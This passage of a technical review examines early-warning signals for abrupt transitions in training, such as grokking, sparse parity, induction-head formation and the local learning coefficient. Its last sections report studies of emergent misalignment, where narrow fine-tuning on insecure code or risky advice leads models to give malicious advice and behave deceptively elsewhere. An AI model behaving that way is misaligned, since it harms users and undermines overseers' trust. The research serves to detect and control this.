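This gives about 13,300 steps at H = 0.78 and about 1,260 at H = 0.65. The fit explains 54% of the variance in the remaining time, and the 95% prediction interval is about ±6,000 steps. The paper also gives a much smaller average error of 4.1%, but this is the error at the last step before grokking, where always predicting immediate grokking would do even better.

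Without measuring the entropy, a developer could simply predict the mean grokking time. The published confidence interval for that mean implies a standard deviation of roughly 4,000 steps between runs, while the formula leaves an error of about 3,000 steps, so using the entropy probably improves the forecast only moderately. Truong and colleagues found that the entropy did better than six other predictors, including the weight norm and training accuracy, but they did not compare it with the number of steps already taken.

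They interpret the exponent of 1.65 as consistent with critical slowing down, but it implies that the entropy falls faster as grokking approaches. According to the formula, the entropy falls about 2.5 times as fast 1,000 steps before grokking as it does 10,000 steps before. The study also did not measure recovery from small disturbances.

To test whether entropy controls grokking, Truong and colleagues replaced each activation with a mix of 90% the original and 10% another example's activation, and trained on both versions. Mixing keeps the activations from concentrating in a few directions. It delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, and by about 8,300 when they also kept the weight norm on its usual course. This is good evidence that a change in the norm does not cause the delay, but weaker evidence about entropy, because mixing also feeds the output layer activations that come partly from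 other examples, which could slow learning by itself. The researchers acknowledge such side effects. All ten networks in the basic mixing experiment still grokked.

In the paper's own control experiment, any entropy threshold near 0.6 would have given a false warning of a jump in test accuracy. A multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention, learned its training examples for addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

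### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to predict much earlier whether a network would generalise at all. They had noticed that the loss often oscillates in networks that grok. To measure the oscillation, they filtered out the slow trend in the training loss and calculated the energy of what remained, which is essentially its variance, over the first 400 steps. In a typical successful run on addition modulo 97, the network memorised the training data within 300 steps and generalised at about step 7,000, so the signal could give more than 6,000 steps of warning.

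The researchers trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then drew one heat map of early oscillations in the loss and another of validation accuracy at step 10,000. The maps looked similar, but each point had different settings, and generalisation was most common when both the learning rate and the weight decay were small. A forecaster could therefore have used the settings to predict generalisation without looking at the loss. Showing that the oscillations add predictive information would require comparing runs that have the same settings and differ only in their random starting weights.

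Notsawo and colleagues also note that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without producing grokking. They count every run that generalises as grokking, even without a delay, so the map does not distinguish late jumps from early generalisation. A network that has not generalised by step 10,000 may still do so later, especially at a low learning rate.

### Tests with a limit on false alarms

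The most demanding test so far is in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which scored forecasters on 466 grokking runs. The runs included transformers trained on modular arithmetic and simpler networks trained on MNIST digits, and some runs had interventions that changed the grokking time by up to a hundredfold. Howe chose the forecasters' thresholds on training runs only and allowed false alarms on at most 5% of the control runs. The baselines included the early-oscillation measure of Notsawo and colleagues.

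On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster met the limit. The controls included networks that had built the relevant internal structure but never generalised, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jumps. Xu had the same difficulty with the operations that never grok.

One forecaster based on a spectral measurement had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. Howe then tested it on new runs with preregistered success criteria, and it raised false alarms on the controls. It had mostly been detecting which runs had received an intervention.

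Forecasting worked better on MNIST. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms on controls that had learned the wrong structure. But when Howe trained the forecaster only on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, the median warning fell to zero. The interventions held the weight norm at values where ordinary networks never generalise, so the features that had prevented false alarms now suppressed correct alarms.

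Howe restored most of the warning by combining a measure of what the network had learned with a range of weight norms taken from earlier studies of the mechanism. The combined signal gave 12,400 steps of warning, or 53% of the delay, and missed no jumps under the same interventions. It requires knowing how grokking works in these networks, and thresholds fitted on MNIST or arithmetic did not transfer to the other.

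*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) also reports lead times and false alarm rates for another spectral signal. Its final test used 5 runs that grokked and 12 controls that did not. With only 12 controls, even a result of no false alarms would be compatible with an underlying false alarm rate of up to 22%.

Independent replication is still rare. Xu extended tests of the commutator defect from modular arithmetic to two more tasks, and Truong and colleagues repeated their addition experiment with five more runs, but both were follow-ups by the original researchers. No other group appears to have published a test of the defect.

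## Small transformers: loss plateaus and the formation of induction heads

In grokking, memorised answers hide the model's progress towards a general solution. But a loss curve can also stay flat and then drop when every training example is new and memorising doesn't help. The simplest case is a task whose answer depends on a few hidden bits. The best-known case in language models is the formation of induction heads, small circuits that reuse earlier parts of a text.

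### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits determine the label from examples alone. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that many kinds of network can do this, including small transformers and even some single neurons. In most of them, the error stays near 50% for a long time and then drops quickly.

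The error stays flat because finding only some of the relevant bits does not reduce it. If 4 of 51 bits determine the label, there are 249,900 possible sets of relevant bits. A network that used only three of the correct bits would still be right only half the time, because the fourth is equally likely to flip the label or leave it unchanged.

Gradient descent doesn't seem to find the right set by random search. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, but in a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none succeed near the start. Runs with the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time, even when they trained on different examples.

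The gradient contains a weak signal from the beginning. Take a ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, with the loss −y times its output. The gradient for weight i is the average of −yxᵢ, with inputs whose bits have a negative sum counting as zero. If bit i is one of the four, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit, because xᵢ² = 1, and leaves a product of three bits. Otherwise the product has five bits. Whether the sum is positive correlates more strongly with a product of three bits than with a product of five, so the average gradient has a size of about 0.0011 for the four relevant weights and 0.00007 for the other 47. (These correlations are Fourier coefficients, the counterpart for bits of the sines and cosines in modular addition.)

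On a single example, the gradient for each weight is −1, 0 or +1, so a learner would have to average gradients over about 380,000 examples before the signal matched the noise. Gradient descent does this averaging during training, because the steady part of the gradient moves a relevant weight in proportion to the number of steps, while noise moves it only in proportion to the square root of that number.

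Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network exactly. It divides the bits into k groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of every group and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at 1 and training follows the exact average gradient, only the k relevant weights change, and they all obey

dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹

This is the growth law that Rawal and DeWeese found for k small layers in a row. For k = 4, the solution is w = 1/√(1 − 2t), which grows without limit as t approaches 0.5. With 100 bits in each group, the irrelevant bits mask the relevant one until w reaches about 5, so the error stays at 49% or more for the first 96% of the run. The relevant weights have grown by 41% at the halfway point, and anyone who knew to track them could forecast the drop by extrapolating 1/w², which falls linearly with time. As in linear networks, there is no critical slowing down to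 detect.

An observer can track the hidden variable without knowing the hidden bits, from how far the weights have moved. Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Subtracting the starting weights removes their random differences, so a steady drift can stand out while the loss is still flat. The measure clearly separated learning from training on noise, where the weights wander. It works so well partly because the solution depends on a few individual weights, which we can't expect of most tasks. It is less clear how well the measure would forecast the drop in loss, because the study set no alarm threshold and reported no lead times or false alarm rates.

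### Abrupt learning in a one-layer transformer

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied plateaus in transformers. In its main task, the network receives a list of 16 numbers and must copy the first, then give the sum, modulo 17, of each neighbouring pair, so that 5, 14, 6 becomes 5, 2, 3. Each training step used 256 new lists.

The network has to combine the right numbers to solve the task, which it does with attention. For each position in the sequence, an attention head computes how much information to take from every earlier position, and the table of these amounts is called the attention map. After training, each output takes its information almost entirely from the one or two inputs it depends on.

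During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, which was the easy part of the task, but the rest of its output was mostly one repeated number. Within about 50 steps, the share of outputs that matched the next output rose to about 0.8. The network's internal representations of different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Other tasks also had partial solutions. In multi-digit addition, for example, the network first learned whether the sum begins with a 0 or a 1.

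Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Repetition and similarity declined over the same steps.

They then intervened on the attention map to see whether it controls the plateau:

| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start | Faster learning; similarity peaks at about 0.6, and only briefly |
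| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 from the start | Much slower learning; repetition and similarity stay high for longer |
| Fix the embeddings and attention weights at their final values and train the rest | Much faster learning with no significant plateau |
| Fix the final values of the embeddings and output layer, or of the layers after attention | The plateau remains |

Multiplying the attention pushes a slow variable, but it also changes what the later layers receive for the rest of the run. The last two rows are stronger evidence. The plateau disappears when the model is given the finished attention map but not when it is given other finished parts, so learning where to attend is the bottleneck. Why this learning is so slow remains unexplained.

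Forecasters can't use the attention measure on a new task, because they would need to know which positions the network should attend to. Repetition and similarity don't require this knowledge, but neither works as a warning across all tasks. In a task that asks for running totals, neighbouring outputs did not repeat, although the network still used only a few different numbers. In another task, where the correct output repeats the first input throughout, similarity reached about 0.5 after a single step and the loss had no noticeable plateau.

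Gopalani and Hu found the same pattern in real language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Similarity may therefore be informative about the first plateau of a training run, but there is no evidence yet that it rises again before later abilities appear.

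*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) had earlier found a similar plateau in a BERT model trained to fill in missing entries of a matrix. The model first copied the masked input, then switched to computing the missing entries when the loss dropped.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which a language model reads as several tokens (words or pieces of words). When the first piece appears again, the second is an obvious guess, even if the model never met the name in training. In general, after a sequence A B … A, the guess is B. An induction head makes this guess with two attention heads in successive layers:

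1. At the position of B, a head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies its identity. The representation of B now also records that A came before it.
2. At the second A, a head in the later layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token. It finds B.
3. This later head copies B into the prediction and so makes B more likely as the next token.

The steps work for any A and B, including random tokens. They need two layers because attention to a position depends only on the information stored there, and B's position has no information about A until the earlier head copies it there.

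### An abrupt change in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of the text it has read so far, by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, the loss was lower on the 500th token by less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct token was therefore less than 16% higher at the 500th position than at the 50th before the rise, and about 49% higher after it.

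Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues detected them by feeding the models repeated random tokens and scoring how strongly each head attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The only bump in the training loss curve, a small one, also occurred in this window. The models got worse at some predictions, as induction would suggest. For example, they gave "Mrs Potter" a lower probability after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". One-layer models showed none of these changes.

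Except for those trained on a different dataset, all the models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the shared window is weaker evidence of a universal threshold than 34 independent runs would be.

Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from finished and partly trained models to test whether induction heads produce the improvement. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run these tests on their largest models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing a head from the final model shows only that the model depends on it at that point in training, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

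Another of their experiments bears on formation more directly. Attention compares a query from the current position with a key at every earlier one. The modified "smeared key" mixes each position's key with the one before it, in a proportion that the network learns:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

A single layer can then match on the preceding token. As predicted, one-layer models now acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it earlier, so making the circuit easier to build moved the jump. Olsson and colleagues consider this evidence weak for large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

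In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations fixed while training networks on synthetic data. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change. This suggests that the change happens when the last of several necessary parts forms.

The data seem to contribute gradually too. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training texts did most to build induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run, with no cluster at the jump. When the researchers replaced the most influential texts during the jump (steps 1,400 to 1,500), influential texts from earlier or later in training worked better than random ones at every stage. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the texts in that window masked. So no special batch of data sets off the jump, but this does not identify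 the quantity that accumulates.

Researchers can track induction heads during training without having the finished network, because the test on repeated random tokens works for any language model. In modular addition they need the finished network, since each network has its own key frequencies. But researchers could design the induction test only because they had already worked out the mechanism, and its score rises together with the ability, so it gives little or no warning. A forecast would be useful even for this one circuit. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that the point at which the heads appear is related to the final validation loss, though appearing earlier is not consistently better or worse.

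### Nineteen dimensions, three of which form the head

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reduces the formation of an induction head to a few variables. The paper's network reads N pairs, each an item followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and must give its label. Items and labels are random vectors of D numbers, so the network can't learn the pairs in advance.

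The network has two attention layers and a linear output layer, with 28D² weights in total, or 280,000 for D = 100. Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves these weights in only 19 dimensions, whatever the size of the network. The proof uses a symmetry of the data, whose distribution stays the same when all the item vectors are rotated together. The average gradient therefore has no preferred direction among them. A block of weights that acts the same way in every direction can only multiply its input by a single number. Blocks that handle positions need two numbers, because the task pairs the position codes of items and labels in a fixed way. If the weights have this form, the gradient does too, so the weights still have it after the next step. All-zero weights have this form, so a network that starts from them keeps it throughout training.

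The dynamics of these 19 numbers are exactly closed but, as with the overlaps of student and teacher networks, this closure is not slaving. The theorem doesn't establish whether weights pushed out of the 19-dimensional subspace would return to it.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make up an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. For this version they proved how long each number takes to reach ½:

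| Number | Its role | Time to reach ½, for large N |
|---|---|---|
| γ | The output layer passes on the label that the later attention layer retrieves | proportional to N |
| β | The repeated item attends to the label that carries a matching item | proportional to N² |
| α | Each label attends to the item before it | proportional to N², and always last |

Untrained attention weights every position equally, so the network at first receives an average of the whole context. The correct label makes up about 1/(2N) of this average, because the context holds N items and N labels. This is enough for γ to grow at a rate proportional to 1/N, and the network begins to output the average. β can then grow, but its growth also depends on how much of each item untrained attention copies to the position of its label. That amount is also of order 1/N, so β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N². Once β and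 γ have grown, α grows quickly and the head is soon complete. Doubling the number of pairs in a long context therefore makes the plateau about four times as long, and simulations matched this scaling.

The result relies on many simplifying assumptions. The theorem about 19 dimensions assumes that the weights start at exactly zero, that training follows the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred directions. The network appends each layer's output to its input, whereas an ordinary transformer adds the two, and it has only attention layers and an output layer. The law for the waiting time also assumes very small steps, perpendicular vectors of equal length, and a question that always concerns the last pair. Text meets none of these conditions on the data. Still, when Muşat and colleagues trained a more standard two-layer attention network on a similar task,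 its final weights had much the same simple structure.

To read α, β and γ from the weights, one has to know the circuit well enough to choose which blocks to inspect. Even then, γ gives a poor warning that the induction head is about to form. In long contexts, it appears after a tiny fraction of the wait for the head, and a one-layer network could also learn to output the average label, although it can never form the head. β would give a more relevant warning, but we can't tell from the theory how much of the wait remains when β reaches ½.

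### The local learning coefficient

A more general approach is to measure the shape of the loss around the current weights, without asking what the network is learning. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the set of almost equally good weights shrinks as one becomes stricter about what counts as good. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

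V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in simple cases.

With one weight and the loss w², the good weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = ½. With the loss w⁴, V = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. So λ is roughly half the number of directions that affect the loss, with very flat directions adding less than ½ each. Unlike sharpness, λ doesn't depend on how steep a quadratic valley is, so the loss 100w² also gives λ = ½.

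In practice, researchers let the weights wander at random near their current position w*, held back by a tether, and average the loss. With n data points and a setting β that controls how far the weights wander, the estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

For a valley with loss ½hw² and a weak tether, the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, so the formula correctly gives ½ for any curvature h.

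Interest in λ comes from Bayesian statistics, where a model spreads its belief over all weights that could explain the data. For n data points, the preferred region is roughly the one with the smallest

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ 10 higher. Bayesian inference favors the simple solution until n is about 9,100, then switches abruptly to the complicated one. This switch happens as data accumulate, and its connection to gradient descent is only an analogy.

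### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the λ curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and circuits within each stage.

| Steps | What changed |
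|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common longer phrases and starts to use word positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop; λ falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs, which began from different random starts. A second transformer, which learned to do linear regression from examples in its context, also went through stages that matched changes in its behaviour. For that transformer, the sharpness and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues don't explain why λ fell in the language model's third stage, which doesn't fit the Bayesian example, where a lower loss comes with a higher λ.

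The stages roughly coincided with the changes in behaviour, and λ did not clearly change before them. In-context learning improved only after the boundary at step 8,500, so that boundary could be read as a warning, but the method smooths the whole curve before looking for boundaries, which a forecaster can't do during a run. The boundary at step 17,000 would apparently have been a false alarm, and in three of the five runs λ levelled off once more after that, though the estimates are noisy late in training. The study did not alter λ, so it doesn't test whether λ controls behaviour.

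Another measurement in the same model did change early. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the directions that future previous-token heads write to began to align with those that future induction heads read from. This happened before any measurable change in the induction circuit's attention patterns or in the behaviour it supports. The alignment can be computed from the weights alone, but Hoogland and colleagues chose the heads by what they later became. A forecaster would have to check every pair of heads and know how many such links form without leading to an induction circuit.

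Estimating λ requires no knowledge of the solution. For this small model, it took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, though a version with fewer random walks took about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips. A change in λ doesn't identify the ability behind it, so Hoogland and colleagues still had to test the model's behaviour and inspect its heads to find out what it had learned.

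## Correlated losses as a warning, and the disputed case of emergent misalignment

A network's average loss can stay flat while its losses on individual examples begin to rise and fall together. Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose using these shared fluctuations as a warning of an upcoming transition. Their method applies the idea of critical slowing down to training and doesn't require knowing which circuit is about to form. They tested it on four transitions. The fourth was emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later studies disagree about whether this change is abrupt.

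### From single losses to a covariance matrix

The method starts with a fixed set of N examples, called the probe set. At regular intervals during training, the observer records the loss ℓᵢ on each example i and keeps the most recent recordings as a sliding window. The covariance matrix has the entries

Cᵢⱼ = average over the window of (ℓᵢ − mean of ℓᵢ)(ℓⱼ − mean of ℓⱼ)

Diagonal entries measure how much each loss fluctuates, and the others measure whether two losses fluctuate together. Hennick and Corlouer call this matrix the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a similar object in quantum physics. Each eigenvector is a pattern of losses that move together, and its eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of that pattern. Two numbers summarise the eigenvalues:

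spectral heat capacity = variance of the λₖ

participation ratio = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

The participation ratio is roughly the number of patterns that take part in the fluctuations. With three examples, the calculation fits in a table.

| Behaviour of the three losses | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with variance 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
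| Variance 1, correlation 0.5 between each pair | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Variance 1, correlation 0.9 between each pair | 2.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| Independent, with variances 4, 1 and 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent with variance 1, plus a steady fall of 6 in every loss | 10, 1, 1 | 18 | 1.41 |

In the first three rows, no single loss becomes more variable, but the growing correlation raises the heat capacity and lowers the participation ratio. The average of the three losses would also fluctuate more, so a plot of it might reveal the change. But if the third loss moved against the other two with the same strength of correlation, the average would fluctuate less than if the losses were independent, and a plot of it would hide the change. The matrix would still show it, because its eigenvalues would still be 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

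The last two rows are false signals. One noisy example produces a higher heat capacity than three strongly correlated ones. A steady fall in all the losses during ordinary learning produces a far higher heat capacity, because the covariance subtracts each loss's mean over the window but not its trend. An observer therefore has to remove the trend before attributing a rise to shared fluctuations.

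The measurement takes little compute because it only requires evaluating the network on the probe set, without computing gradients. Hennick and Corlouer also give a second version for the first few steps of training, before a window is available. It perturbs the weights with small Gaussian noise and records how the losses respond.

### Why shared fluctuations might come first

For a continuous transition, the argument extends the rise in variance near a flattening minimum. Let w be the displacement along the flattening direction, V its variance, and gᵢ the slope of example i's loss along that direction. A small displacement changes each loss by gᵢw, which adds gᵢgⱼV to the covariance of losses i and j. All these contributions belong to one pattern, with the eigenvalue

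λ = V Σgᵢ²

If the curvature drops tenfold under constant noise, V and λ rise about tenfold. Once λ dominates the other eigenvalues, the heat capacity rises about a hundredfold.

This result depends on the noise staying constant. If minibatch noise instead weakens in proportion to the curvature, V stays almost unchanged. If the probe examples also resemble the training examples, their squared slopes gᵢ² shrink in the same proportion, because the noise comes from differences between examples' slopes. The eigenvalue then falls tenfold instead of rising, so the signal would fade as the transition approached.

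The window also has to be long compared with the time the network takes to recover from a disturbance, and this time grows near the transition. With 100 examples and 20 recordings, even independent noise gives a participation ratio of only about 16. If each example's loss instead follows its own slow random walk, the ratio drops to about 2.5 whenever the examples far outnumber the recordings. Slower fluctuations can therefore lower the ratio even when the losses are independent. The same effect made random walks in weight space look low-dimensional.

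Hennick and Corlouer also give an argument that does not require a flattening valley. An ability affects many examples, so moving the weights in a direction that improves it must change the losses on those examples together. Training moves a little way in this direction before the ability works, so the losses should begin to vary together before then. The argument is plausible, but it describes a progress measure and applies equally to a network leaving a saddle.

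Hennick and Corlouer accept that a first-order transition between two separate valleys gives no such warning, with a partial exception for nucleation, in which a small region of the new state forms and then spreads. An observer might detect that region early. In neural networks, they describe a first-order transition as the discovery of a narrow valley, followed by rapid growth along it. They connect this to silent alignment, the early settling of directions in linear networks. But a linear network that starts from small weights leaves a saddle by continuous growth and has no barrier to cross. If the heat capacity rises before the network's loss drops, this growth causes the rise, not critical slowing down.

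They also take an earlier rise in the heat capacity than in the participation ratio as a sign that the network is passing through a single bottleneck, after which other directions become active. If the participation ratio rises first, they infer that several directions are softening together until one pulls ahead. The steady fall in the table is a reason for caution because it also raises the heat capacity and concentrates the fluctuations in one pattern, without a bottleneck.

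### Four tests without a false alarm rate

The four tests covered deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment. Hennick and Corlouer found the expected early rise in essentially all of them without tuning the method. This breadth is encouraging, because the progress measures for modular addition and induction heads each work for only one mechanism. But the researchers already knew where each transition occurred and looked for the rise relative to that point. As Howe points out, they report no lead times, false alarm rates, calibration or comparison with simpler baselines.

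The missing controls matter because a signal that needs no labels can respond to many things. Howe's spectral signal for grokking, for example, had mainly detected the experimenter's interventions. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) counted alarms from other label-free measures in image networks that sometimes got worse during training. One measure, an estimate of the activations' dimension, set off an alarm in six or seven of the 13 runs without a decline. The heat capacity may not do as badly, but these results make a success on four known transitions much less informative.

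Changes to the learning rate can cause false alarms. Near a minimum, the variance of the weights is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the heat capacity is roughly proportional to the square of that rate. Developers often raise the learning rate gradually at the start of a run, and a tenfold increase would raise the heat capacity about a hundredfold even if no transition were approaching. The participation ratio would stay the same if all the fluctuations grew by the same factor. A network at the edge of stability can also cause false alarms, because its swings along the sharpest directions can move many losses together for thousands of steps, whatever it is learning.

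The choice of examples determines what the method can detect. Suppose that 1,000 losses have independent fluctuations of variance 1, and that a new ability adds a shared fluctuation of variance 1 to some of them. If it affects 500 examples, the heat capacity rises by about 250. If it affects ten, the heat capacity rises by only 0.1, and if it affects none, the heat capacity doesn't change. Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge this limit and compare it to quantum chemistry, where a poor choice of basis functions can cause a calculation to miss the breaking of a chemical bond. A random sample was enough for their simple tasks. For a large language model, a developer would have to guess which examples a future ability will affect, which is hardest for unexpected abilities.

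Howe scored a warning signal for induction heads on 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The induction heads became effective between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm fired when the previous-token head, an earlier part of the circuit, reached a fixed score, which gave a median warning of 975 steps. On the 15 runs kept for testing, the forecasts were all correct, and their typical width was 300 steps, compared with a spread of 1,750 steps across all the runs. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

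As controls, Howe trained 15 networks that could not acquire the ability, ten on data without repeated sequences and five with only one layer, and none set off the alarm. Howe then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and the alarm fired in all ten controls. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate made the warning 2.27 times as long, so Howe replaced the fixed lead with a ratio, the time of the alarm divided by the time at which the ability appeared. Across 80 runs, this ratio was typically 84%.

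Howe's alarm depends on knowing that previous-token heads form before induction heads. The covariance method is attractive because it does not need this knowledge, and the same runs and controls would test it well.

### Emergent misalignment and the turning adapter

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code that the user had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in unrelated conversations. Models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. This spread from a narrow bad behaviour to broadly harmful ones is called emergent misalignment.

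Many of the follow-up studies keep the original weights fixed and train a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix. At rank 1, B and A are each a single vector, so the adapter can push the model's activations in only one direction. If a rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned, its direction is a natural candidate for an order parameter.

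Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, built such adapters and found that their direction changed abruptly. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they saw misalignment directions form over a narrow window of steps in several model families and sizes. To detect the turn, they compared the adapter vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

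cosine similarity of (v at t − 5) − (v at t) and (v at t + 5) − (v at t)

A straight path gives −1, a right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Random movement can also raise this number. The expected value is near 0 if the vector moves like a random walk, and near +0.5 if it jitters independently around a fixed point. An adapter that has nearly stopped moving can therefore seem to rotate, so analysts have to ignore very small movements.

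The length of the gradient may give an earlier warning. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that it peaks well before the model's behaviour changes, and *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* treats the peak as an early-warning signal. But misalignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in their models' behaviour, and it came last, after the changes in style and persona. The peak may therefore mostly reflect those larger changes, which harmless fine-tuning can also produce.

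### A reproduction without the transition

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the abrupt change in Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-weight language model. They wrote safe counterparts to a dataset of risky financial advice, which gave 6,000 matched pairs. They trained the model first on risky answers, then on safe ones, then on risky ones again, and used the opposite order in other runs. Some runs used a rank-1 adapter, as Turner and colleagues had, and others used a rank-32 adapter. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model score them.

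The models became misaligned, but the internal signals did not reliably accompany the change. In the first phase of the rank-1 run, the turning measure peaked suddenly at about step 200, but Rao and colleagues could not match this peak to a change in behaviour. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient also peaked near step 200, which they regard as spurious, and again at about steps 700 and 1,400, when the training data changed. At step 700 the model switched to safe advice, so an alarm based on that gradient peak would have warned of misalignment just as the training began to remove it.

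This is good evidence against using either signal as a general alarm, but weaker evidence that Turner and colleagues were wrong about their own runs. The peak at step 200 could be the turn they described, and Rao and colleagues compare it with behaviour scores from the runs with the larger adapter. Rao and colleagues also studied one model and mainly one dataset. A direct reproduction would need closely spaced behaviour scores from the same rank-1 runs that showed the peak.

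Rao and colleagues also found that the apparent hysteresis in their first results came largely from the length of the answers. Only 40 safe examples had seemed to cure the misalignment, and training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again after the cure.

### Gradual, late or absent

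Other studies suggest that the change can be gradual. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models with 14 and 32 billion weights on several narrow datasets. In most cases, each halving of the training loss added about the same amount of misalignment. In one of these settings, they varied the learning rate schedule to look for a solution that fitted the data equally well with less misalignment, but found no strong example. This smooth relation would make the ordinary training loss a hard baseline for other warning signals to beat, though misalignment could still jump during training if the loss fell quickly.

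Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked how often the effect occurs. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, using two random seeds for each, and compared every model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned if its answers to 240 prompts were significantly worse than the copy's. Only two models were misaligned with both seeds, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion). Three more were misaligned with one seed. GPT-4o, in which Betley and colleagues first saw the effect, became misaligned again.

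Where misalignment appeared, it usually appeared after the model had learned to write insecure code. At the last checkpoint without a significant difference, the affected models had completed 93% of that learning on average. Schreiber and Goldstein describe this as late in training, but in DeepSeek-V3.1 that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. The delay after learning the task resembles grokking, although the apparent onset depends partly on the test. Four times as many answers would let the test detect a difference half as large, so misalignment that rose gradually would seem to begin earlier.

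The result also depends on the training data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned according to the same test, on average after completing only 39% of the task learning. This advice overlaps with the test's questions about harm and safety, so some of the misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a spread to new areas.

Some evidence suggests that emergent misalignment can be controlled. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment while keeping 97.7% of the task performance. They also cite a method by Casademunt and colleagues that suppresses chosen internal features during fine-tuning and reduces misalignment about tenfold. Neither result shows that a single variable governs the change.

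### Predicting an event without an agreed date

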